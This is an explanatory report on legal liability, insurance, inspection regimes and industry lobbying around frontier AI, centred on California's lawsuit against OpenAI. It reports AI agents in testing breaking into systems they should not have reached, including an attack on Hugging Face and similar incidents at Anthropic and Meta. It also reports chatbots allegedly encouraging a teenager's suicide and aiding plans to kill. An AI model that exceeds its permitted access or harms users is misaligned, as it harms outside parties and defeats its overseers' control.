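OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, so the count means little unless we know how serious each incident was and how OpenAI defined a loss of control. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide those details.

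The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted only 80 losses of control as violations, the two companies would owe at most $400,000 in total. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading statement, they would owe up to $5 billion. Courts have used large counts before. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California $302 million for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

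California wants a court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order could matter more than any money the company has to pay. A judge who granted it would have to decide what counts as secure, and might need an expert to check on the company for years.

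The state has not brought a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the state's nuisance law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies comes closest to an SB 53 claim.

OpenAI has a separate agreement with the state. When Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, the company made binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The lawsuit doesn't include a claim for breach of that agreement.

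According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the suit by pointing to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said OpenAI's competitors had found the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. These disclosures help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

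### Enforcing promises through deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive statements under a law that doesn't mention AI. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. States have similar laws. A company's promise can therefore have legal consequences even if no statute required the company to make it.

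In 2024, the Texas Attorney General challenged an accuracy claim by Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI software that summarised patients' records. Pieces had advertised a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000, which the Attorney General alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures and to warn customers about harmful uses.

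The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under its general law. It obtains an order, then can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews.

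Safety promises are harder to enforce than advertised error rates. A company that sincerely promises a test and later changes its mind in public may not have deceived anyone. It can also argue that an essay about AI risk isn't advertising and so has stronger protection as free speech. Nike made a similar argument about its statements on factory conditions, but California's Supreme Court rejected it in 2002 because the statements were meant to help sell shoes. A safety framework that a developer's sales staff show to customers would probably count as advertising for the same reason.

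Deception law can also punish the more careful of two companies. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before its staff use the model, and does so nine times out of ten. Another promises nothing and tests half its models. Only the first has made a false statement, and it could reduce its legal risk just by deleting the promise.

Several things limit this effect. Business customers may demand a promise before they buy, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish something. A company that stays silent about a serious known danger can still be liable for a misleading omission. California's law also bans unfair practices, whatever the company has promised. The White House accord gives prosecutors slightly more grounds for a case, since a signatory that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor could face a deception claim. But a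 company that says only that it "will aim to" do something can almost never be shown to have broken its promise.

### Harm to chatbot users

The best-known AI liability cases come from families of teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. The company's service lets users talk to fictional characters. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company.

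In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

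Character Technologies banned users under 18 from open-ended chats starting in November 2025, an expensive change for a company with many young users. The lawsuits probably contributed to the decision, but legislators and the FTC were also putting pressure on companies that offer companion chatbots.

Changes followed the lawsuit even more quickly in Raine v. OpenAI. The parents of a 16-year-old sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. A week later, OpenAI announced parental controls and other changes. It denies responsibility and has said that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. The case was still proceeding in December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast*.

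OpenAI had another reason to respond quickly. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have held up its plan to become a for-profit company, met its lawyers that same week, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Bonta left the choice of measures to OpenAI, saying "We're interested in the outcome". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that by late September he was "encouraged" by the company's actions. The attorneys general's power over such an important transaction may have brought faster results than a lawsuit alone would have.

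States began suing in 2026, starting with Florida on 1 June. Florida brought ten counts against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. The counts include deception, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). By November, at least eight states had sued over harm to children and adults. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

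Other claimants never used the chatbot. In April, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These cases are harder to win because a person chose to do the harm, so the claimant has to show that the company should have foreseen it and had a duty to act. They are also closer to what worries people about frontier AI, which is that a criminal will use a model against strangers.

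### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European product liability has been strict since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. A 2024 directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several rules make this easier to prove for AI:

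- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.
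- The maker remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates, or from its failure to supply a needed security update.

The maker can rebut these presumptions. In most countries, it can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. An AI developer might use this defence for an unexpected behaviour, but the defence would fail if other researchers had already described the problem.

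The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. Companies can't claim, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss such as a tax penalty. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because it is a company and because one of the models that attacked it was an unreleased version in an internal test.

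The link to mandatory safety rules will also be weaker at first than lawmakers intended, because the AI Act's requirements for hiring software and other high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027 or later. The European Commission proposed a second directive, on fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so people whose losses fall outside product liability still depend on 27 national legal systems.

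### What insurers cover, exclude and demand

Ordinary business insurance policies often don't mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for AI losses that it didn't account for in its premiums. Some insurers have responded by excluding such losses. In January 2026, new optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard liability wording that many American insurers use. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI.

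Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying out if a system does worse than its seller promised. Armilla began selling a similar policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard and an audit. Such insurers typically want to see test results before setting a price, and may require monitoring or human review of important decisions.

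An insurer can reward safety by charging safer companies lower premiums. Of the two accounting chatbots in the earlier example, one makes 5 serious errors per 10,000 conversations and the other makes 50. Over 100,000 conversations, they would make 50 and 500 errors. If one error in ten led to a $20,000 claim, the expected cost would be $100,000 for the first chatbot and $1 million for the second. An insurer that could measure the difference could charge the careful company up to $900,000 less. If it couldn't, it would charge both companies about the same.

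Insurers have more trouble with failures that happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year. It will get more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the firms use the same model and would fail together, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average cost is the same, but the shared failure could bankrupt the insurer.

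Frontier developers can't insure against most of what they warn about. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei thinks a swarm of misaligned agents could do.

### Evidence that liability reduces harm

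Nobody has measured the effect of liability on AI accidents, but economists have studied changes in liability law in other fields. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared American states before and after they adopted no-fault car insurance, which limits drivers' liability for accidents. They estimated that the reduced liability increased traffic deaths by about 6%. They also found that more insurance led to more deaths, presumably because insured drivers were less careful. An AI insurer that doesn't check its customers' safety could have the same effect.

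The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty can't sue for malpractice but other patients can. The possibility of a lawsuit increased spending on hospital treatment by about 5%, with no measurable improvement in patients' health. Doctors may have ordered extra tests to protect themselves in court. AI developers who fear lawsuits could similarly add long warnings and needless refusals, which would make their products less useful without making them safer.

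Two studies of pollution are more directly relevant to companies that can't pay for the harm they do. Akey and Appel (2021) examined a 1998 decision by the US Supreme Court that protected parent companies from some of their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, mainly because they invested less in pollution control. Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers obtain a bond or similar guarantee, so that they couldn't escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of the production moved to larger firms with better records.

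A legislature could likewise require AI developers to carry insurance, which would help with losses in the millions or low billions. American nuclear law provides for larger losses. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all reactor operators must contribute to a shared fund, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators aren't liable beyond that. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, but with only a dozen or so members it would be too small for the worst cases.

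Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, which would give them a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. When an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose an incident did $10 million of harm, and the same conduct had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $500 million, so the developer would pay that amount on top of the $10 million.

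Courts would have to estimate probabilities that experts disagree about by factors of a hundred. American law also normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the award in this example would be 50 times the compensation. Weil's approach would also need someone willing to sue. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of warning he has in mind, but the company decided not to sue.

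## What inspections and industry self-regulation achieved in older industries

Nobody has measured whether inspections or industry self-regulation make AI safer, but governments and companies have tried both for decades in factories, chemical plants, nuclear power and aviation. Researchers have compared firms in some of these schemes with similar firms outside them.

### Random safety inspections in California

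Inspectors usually visit workplaces that have recently had accidents or complaints. Injuries tend to fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes, so it is hard to tell what the visit achieved. Between 1996 and 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency inspected some randomly chosen employers in dangerous industries.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 employers that a government agency had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own logs, because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which could make inspections seem to cause injuries.

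| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | About −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injury claims | −26% | About −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence on jobs is fairly strong, but an inspection could have cut sales by several per cent without the study detecting it.

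In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) estimated the benefit of one inspection at very roughly $230,000 over five years, counting medical costs and lost production and earnings. He assumed all these costs fell by 26%. If they fell only as much as the number of injuries did, the benefit would be about $85,000.

The study covers only single-site firms with at least ten employees. It also can't measure any precautions that uninspected firms took because an inspector might come. If those precautions were substantial, the inspection programme as a whole did more good than the comparison shows.

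The same researchers later studied federal inspections. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes these as aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. In 2023 the researchers reported that a randomly assigned inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

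### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the careless ones. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

The six codes of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation program, contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the results. By the late 1990s the industry's trade association had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes.

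*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same industry.

Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because it lost statistical significance in an analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their pollution more honestly, and the study covers only one of the programme's aims. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' reductions in pollution.

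The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Companies outside the trade association contributed to that fall too, so it does not prove that self-regulation succeeded.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme partly shielded the worst polluters from scrutiny. Because every member could display the same badge, outsiders found it harder to identify the worst polluters, so those firms had less reason to improve. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join a scheme to hide among better ones, and moral hazard when members make less effort after joining.

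Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated in 2013 that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a separate study that year, they found that membership cut industrial accidents by more than half. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion can destroy the owner's plant, while toxic releases mostly harm other people, so companies would have had their own reasons to use the programme's advice on accidents.

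In 2002, industry representatives said they had replaced the scheme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### The nuclear operators' institute

During the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. In December 1979, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and spread lessons from incidents like the one in Ohio.

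About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers from other power companies, who watch the staff at work, interview them and look for weaknesses. INPO then grades the plant and reports privately to the company's chief executive.

INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, but several other pressures give its reviews force:

- Chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, so a bad one is embarrassing.
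- The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
- A serious accident anywhere could lead the government to restrict every plant. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) for this reason.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

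Peer pressure alone wasn't enough to fix problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the plant's management for years, but conditions changed only after the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

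Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Rees credits INPO with a large improvement in safety, but he had no comparison group because every American operator belonged to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. His study is therefore much better evidence of how INPO influences companies than of how many accidents it has prevented.

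### State laws that required pollution plans

In the 1990s, fourteen American states adopted laws that required plants to study how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing the risk. The laws generally let the plants choose their own goals and methods. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on about 31,000 plants to compare changes at those covered by these laws with changes at plants elsewhere. The covered plants cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution.

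The laws reduced releases by about 30%, but the difference had disappeared six years after they took effect, according to a summary of Bennear's work in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020). Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, or managers may have begun to treat the plans as paperwork. Plants in other states may also have caught up. The laws could still have been worthwhile, since a plant that released 70 tonnes a year instead of 100 for six years would have kept 180 tonnes out of the environment.

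The states that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways that affected pollution. Plants also reported their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can verify them.

These laws are the closest precedent for California's SB 53, although SB 53 also penalises a developer that doesn't follow its plan. The states could compare pounds of chemicals released from year to year, but California has no similar figure for AI risk.

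### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checking, because it cannot hire enough engineers to examine every part of an aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

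The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. The first version activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. In the version that went into service, a false reading from one sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

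Important information about MCAS did not reach the officials who needed it:

- **Pilot training.** FAA training specialists had agreed to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals on the understanding that it worked only at high speed. Some FAA staff knew about the change, but the training specialists did not. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the change and concealed it from them. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions.
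- **Reaction times.** Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten and called the result catastrophic. A House committee found that Boeing did not share this with the FAA.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot in 2022.

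The Boeing employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA depended on the company for their pay and careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

Congress kept delegation but changed its rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and a company can face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot. Before delegating work on new or critical features, the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

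These changes mainly concern the approval of designs. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. A better design review would not have caught this factory error. Still, flying had become much safer during decades of delegation, so the MAX is better evidence against unsupervised delegation than against delegation in general.

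### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Who set the rules | Who checked | Who enforced them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California inspections** | Government | Government inspectors | The same agency, with fines | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| **Responsible Care in the 1990s** | Trade association | Each company | The association, which expelled nobody | No sign of faster cuts in pollution |
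| **INPO** | The industry, on top of government rules | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | Peers, the insurer and, in the end, the NRC | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group |
| **Pollution planning laws** | States required plans; plants chose the goals | Mostly the plants | States, mainly if a plant did not plan | Releases 30% lower, with no difference after six years |
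| **737 MAX** | Government | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | The FAA, without some essential facts | Two crashes and 346 deaths |

Who checked compliance seems to have mattered more than who wrote the rules. Industry wrote the standards for both Responsible Care and INPO, but only INPO sent outsiders to see what companies did and had a regulator to turn to if a company ignored the results. The chemical association behind Responsible Care relied on members' own reports and was reluctant to punish them, so it had little knowledge of what they did and little power over them. The FAA had full power over Boeing but didn't always know when to use it.

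Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports, drawing on King's research, that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Mitch and colleagues found that American security regimes achieved less when their verification or enforcement was weak. The Gujarat experiment showed that outside auditors also need a reason to report honestly.

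The planning laws and Responsible Care's record on accidents show that companies sometimes improve without much outside pressure, especially where a precaution saves them money.

These five well-known cases are not a representative sample, and only the California study used random assignment. The pattern is plausible because it fits the incentives of the people involved, but the cases don't establish it as a general rule.

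### Applying these lessons to AI

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. That gives developers a reason to inspect one another, perhaps through the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. But in the early years of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, American power companies mostly had local monopolies, and regulators usually let them pass safety costs on to customers. An AI developer that invited a rival's engineers in for two weeks could lose trade secrets and then customers. The planned authority would also lack the backing of a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since no American agency licenses frontier developers.

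There are too few AI companies to repeat the California study on them. Suppose 12 developers would each have 10 serious incidents a year, and a regulator inspects six of the developers, chosen at random. A 9% reduction would mean about 5 fewer incidents in the inspected group, but chance alone would typically make the two groups differ by about 11. A regulator could learn more by inspecting a random sample of something more numerous, such as the test environments in which developers run their agents.

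Required plans are most useful where technology changes quickly, companies differ and results are hard to measure, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*. Frontier AI meets all three conditions, but they also make it hard for a regulator to tell a serious plan from one written only to satisfy the rules. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) notes that vague legal duties can lead firms to adopt procedures that courts accept as evidence of care without changing their underlying practices.

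MCAS also shows how a later change can undermine an approval, which is a problem for AI audits too. A sensible rule would require a developer, before giving a model new powers, to tell everyone who relied on the earlier approval. This would take little effort, and the regulator would not have to predict what future models can do.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. Levine and his colleagues could measure harm using compensation claims, and King and Lenox could use pollution reports that the law had required since 1987. AI has no comparable record, and developers' own incident reports have the same weakness as employers' injury logs. Insurance claims and reports from victims such as Hugging Face would provide a partial check.

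*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that companies often change their behaviour in anticipation of a law. A regulator that starts collecting data only when the law takes effect may therefore miss some of the changes it caused.

Most of these industries reformed after people had died. Britain began requiring detailed safety plans for offshore oil platforms after 167 workers died on Piper Alpha in 1988, and the United States made a similar system compulsory after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* warns that regulators can't rely on trial and error when a mistake might be catastrophic.

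AI developers can still learn from smaller failures, and the way INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, shares such lessons may be the most useful part of its work to copy. It collects reports of minor faults from every plant and sends the lessons to the others, mostly in confidence. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report faults but makes it harder for the public to judge the companies, so a regulator should at least see the same reports. The valve failure at an Ohio plant before the Three Mile Island accident hurt nobody, and California's SB 53 would usually not require a developer to report an equally harmless loss of control.

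## How AI companies influence the rules

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to report more kinds of incident, including some that harmed nobody. In September 2025, legislators limited those categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), lists this among 13 changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Such changes may correct a badly drafted rule, but they may also be signs of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or law comes to serve the industry it governs.

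### How capture works

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping out competitors. Industries also have more reason to fight than the public does. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $3 each and earns five companies $40 million each. The public loses $300 million and the companies gain $200 million. Each company would spend a few million dollars on lobbyists to get the rule passed, but hardly anyone would spend a week fighting it to save $3.

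OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Lobbyists sell access to politicians as well as expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their expertise had not changed, so clients had probably been paying for the connection.

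Moves between government and industry don't always make regulators softer. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to show off their skills. A former official can give a small company influence. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral AI in 2023 when he campaigned against strict EU rules for general-purpose models.

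Regulators depend on companies for expertise too. Developers write the frameworks that California enforces, and their engineers help write technical standards. Even an honest engineer will tend to suggest tests their company already runs.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials pay attention to, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts' main worries included weak regulation and no regulation.

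A company can get what it asked for without regulatory capture, because the request may have been reasonable. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss look for evidence that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Wiener's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to:

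- secure the model and make sure they could shut it down completely, before they started training
- assess before release whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor to check their compliance
- show the Attorney General unredacted records on request

A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the list of covered models. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat.

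Companies influenced SB 1047 before it reached Governor Newsom. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to penalise developers before harm occurred. In August, legislators amended the bill to include much of what Anthropic had requested, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it.

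Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and wasn't based on evidence about how AI was developing. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models, and puts most of its duties on fewer companies. He may therefore have cared more about the burden on developers than about which models the bill covered.

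SB 53 began as a milder bill and then lost several of its stronger provisions. The committee's analysis doesn't say who asked for each change, but it quotes a joint letter from three business groups: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version | Position in the joint letter |
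|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required | No request quoted |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $100 million | $500 million | Objected to exempting smaller developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Called even $1 million excessive for paperwork errors |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state | Warned that the summaries could leak |
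| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General could make them | Legislature decides, with yearly advice from a state department | No request quoted |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | Opposed special whistleblower rules for AI |

The business groups argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, and cited DeepSeek. The governor's expert group had made the same point. But covering small developers would also have raised costs for the large companies' rivals and made the bill harder to pass. The higher threshold mainly helped developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, so the business groups probably weren't the ones who wanted it.

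Anthropic supported the final bill. The company preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and warned that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes.

Dropping the audits looks most like capture, because the governor's expert group had emphasised independent evaluation and the analysis gives no safety reason for removing them. But the analysis doesn't show that a developer asked for this change, and Wiener may have accepted a weaker bill to avoid another veto. Illinois has since passed an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than California's would have.

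### Attempts to override state laws

A company that fails to block a state law can ask the federal government to override it. Congress can override state law, which is called preemption, even if the federal rule is weaker than the state's.

| Date | Proposal or action | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
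| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a federal task force to sue over state AI laws | Congress has not turned it into law |
| June 2026 | The Great American AI Act, a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years | The sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, split it into 11 bills |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, one of those bills, which would bar state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting | It went to committee |
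| November 2026 | Trahan's revision, which would override only weaker state laws | She has published a summary but not the full text |

The dates and the details of Trahan's revision come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the 2025 moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

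An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one gives the administration other ways to put pressure on states. Those with "onerous" AI laws could lose some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House used that word to a Utah senator about a bill resembling SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Either measure might have failed anyway, but the timing suggests that the pressure contributed.

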